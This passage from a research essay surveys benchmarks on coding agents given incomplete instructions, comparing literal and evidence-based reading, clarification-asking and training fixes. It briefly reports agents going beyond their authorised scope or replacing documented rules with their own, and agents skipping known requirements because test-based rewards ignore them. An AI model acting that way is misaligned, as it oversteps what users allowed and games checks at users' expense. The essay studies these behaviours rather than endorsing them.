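Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much supervised tuning contributed to these behaviors. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to be more literal, which is equally consistent with supervised tuning on demonstrations that stuck to the wording of the instructions, preference training in which raters marked down unrequested additions, and reinforcement learning on checkable constraints. The silent overrides also have several possible sources.

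How literally these models read instructions also depends on the effort setting and the prompt, neither of which changes the model's weights. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is particularly literal at lower levels of effort, the setting that controls how much it thinks and does. OpenAI says one sentence is almost always enough to redirect GPT-4.1. Training therefore seems to have made literal reading the default without removing the models' ability to read instructions in other ways. Only comparing the versions saved after each training stage could show which stage set that default.

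## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

People who instruct a coding agent may not know everything the job requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", but the shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the response got lost. If 80 of 100 timed-out payments went through, a module that retries them all without checking will charge 80 customers twice.

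The person who asked who played Annie knew which film they meant, so an assistant could ask them. The shop owner doesn't know about the lost responses, so asking won't uncover the problem, and the agent has to look in the logs.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are the ones in the user's instruction, which in this case asks for a module that retries payments. The true requirements are everything the finished work has to do, including charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which starts from the instruction and can change as the agent reads files and runs experiments.

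Each true requirement is a test that the finished work x either passes (1) or fails (0), and the outcome is their product:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for an agent's ability to meet all the true requirements when the instruction states only some of them. A single failure makes the outcome 0. An agent executes an instruction literally if it infers no requirements beyond the stated ones. Such an agent learns of a missing requirement only after it has delivered faulty work and the owner has complained, for example about double charges.

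### The tasks and the simulated user

The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. It may also contain a mistaken idea, such as splitting database text at every comma when some values contain commas. An agent can find evidence for every requirement in the project's code, its records or the program's behavior when it runs. AI agents built on Claude Opus 5 converted fully specified tasks into this form, and human experts reviewed and repaired them.

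GPT-5.6-Terra plays the user and has only the information that user would have. When the agent delivers work that fails, the simulated user sees one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The agent can deliver its work up to four times.

Liu and colleagues ran each model in three conditions. In the literal condition, they told it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification. In the evidence condition, they told it that the owner's messages were evidence and that the owner might be wrong about causes. The full condition used the same prompt as the evidence condition, but the instruction stated all the requirements. The table shows how often the eight frontier models met all five requirements:

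| Model | Literal, first delivery | Evidence, first delivery | Evidence, within four deliveries | Full, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
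| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

Every model did better when told to treat the instruction as evidence, but on the first delivery each was still 53 to 67 points below its own result with full information. The all-or-nothing rule makes this gap look larger. GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% of the individual requirements in the evidence condition and 88.8% in the full condition, a 40-point difference. Across the eight models, the difference ranged from 23 to 43 points.

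Research tasks were harder than software tasks. In the evidence condition, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 17.5% of the software tasks on its first delivery and none of the research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, but a missed research requirement, such as one about controls, causes no error, so the agent has to find it by reading.

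Complaints from the user helped, but a complaint describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the user might see that a connection stayed open after a read had ended. The rule is that the program must close the response exactly once, whether the read finishes, fails or stops halfway. Models fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next delivery and another 15% by the one after. They had not fixed the other 40% by then, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated them.

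### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the evidence condition, including some by four smaller models. In 72 of them, the main failure was mishandling evidence about the requirements:

| What the agent did | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a test that printed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
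| Repaired the reported case and missed the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |

In another 24 runs the agent broke down, for instance by repeating the same call, and in four it broke something that had worked.

Few of these failures look like literal compliance. The exceptions are the ten runs in which the agent followed the owner's mistake and perhaps the eleven in which it fixed only what the owner had reported. Replacing a documented rule with one of the agent's own is closer to overreach.

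Models could differ a great deal on the same task. One task was to build a nightly check for unexpected changes to a company's services. Kimi-K3 met three of the five requirements before any feedback, including two it had worked out from the records. GPT-5.6-Sol met two. It then fixed one symptom the user reported, ran into another symptom of the same problem, and twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

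Making the agent plan first did not help. Liu and colleagues gave three models a plan mode, in which the agent could investigate but not edit until it had written a plan. The share of tasks completed on the first delivery stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3, and fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Those declines were only three tasks for Kimi-K3 and two for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the share of individual requirements met also fell by at least 11 percentage points for both models, so the plan mode probably did make them worse. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

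### Incomplete instructions in real projects

To see how often this problem occurs outside a benchmark, Liu and colleagues took 100 sessions from the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The collection holds almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 56% of the sample, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

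An agent might not have been able to meet 52% of these requirements on its first attempt, because the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if the evidence had appeared at any time before the user stated it, including in errors from the agent's own work. The annotators also knew what the user later asked for, which makes clues easier to spot. The other 48% of the requirements had to come from the user.

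Agents rarely asked for those missing requirements. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Some of that pushback was about ordinary bugs, and developers who share their logs are early adopters and may not be typical.

### What the literal condition can show

Liu and colleagues produced the literal behaviour with a prompt. They told the models not to use documentation, records or failed experiments to infer further requirements, and to leave unmet requirements alone even if fixing them would improve the project. GPT-5.6-Sol's 3.1% therefore mostly shows that it followed the prompt. Every condition included advice on how to interpret the owner, so the study doesn't show how literal these models are by default.

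The low scores are also partly a result of how the tasks were designed. When the AI agents built a task, they had to check that a solution doing exactly what the owner asked would fail a minimum number of requirements. The literal condition thus measures how much literal execution lowers scores on tasks designed to penalize it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still completed 18.8% of the tasks under the literal prompt. No instruction covered more than two requirements, so in those tasks it must have done more than it was told or met the other requirements by accident.

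The evidence condition is more informative about the limits of inference, because these models had information that the instruction might be incomplete or wrong and still missed a good deal. There were no human engineers for comparison, so it is unclear how much a careful person would have found.

Neither condition shows what supervised tuning taught the models. Liu and colleagues tested finished models and say that cost kept them from experimenting with training. A model that had learned from its demonstrations to stick to the wording could get the same score as one that was bad at investigating. Reinforcement learning could also be responsible. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that an agent may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it, because rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour. The software around the model also often includes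 instructions to make minimal changes.

Another benchmark suggests that agents usually understand what the user wants but miss the details of the project. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports that three coding agents were most reliable at identifying a request's intent and scope. Codex identified only 42% of the expected points about how the code was structured.

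Agents encouraged to infer more may also do things the user didn't want, and TiGanEval has no separate penalty for these extras. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) reports that Claude Code went beyond its authorised scope in 17.1% of harmless tasks when the prompt didn't spell out that scope, and in none when it did. The shop owner would be glad if an agent found the double charges in the logs, but might not want it to start issuing refunds.

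### When only the user has the answer

In other tasks, only a person has the missing fact, so searching the project doesn't help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a missing fact.

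Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 9.7, GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3, GPT-6 Astra 65.3, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and Meta's Muse Wonder 79.7. TiGanEval's published results include none of the last three, so they may understate what the best models can now infer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports fairly high scores on 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs, where the agent had to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67 of the tasks.

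An agent should look up why payments time out but ask what counts as a quick pit stop. The instruction alone may not make clear whether to look up a missing detail or ask about it.

Prompts can change how often agents ask for clarification. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for two coding products without changing the models' weights. The success rate rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Some models hardly respond to such prompts. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen 3 Coder never chose to ask about shortened bug reports, even when the prompt said that questions were critical to success.

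A few teams have changed how models are trained. Trinh and colleagues, in the HiL-Bench study, used reinforcement learning on the model Qwen3-32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the improvement wasn't limited to the type of request it was trained on.

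Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, combined supervised tuning with reinforcement learning. They first tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of clarifying questions. It learned to ask, but it used generic templates and asked for details already in the bug report. They then rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. A coding agent solved about as many incomplete bug reports with the finished model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the finished model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Better demonstrations might have achieved some of this without the rewards, as they did in the easier case of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping assistant.
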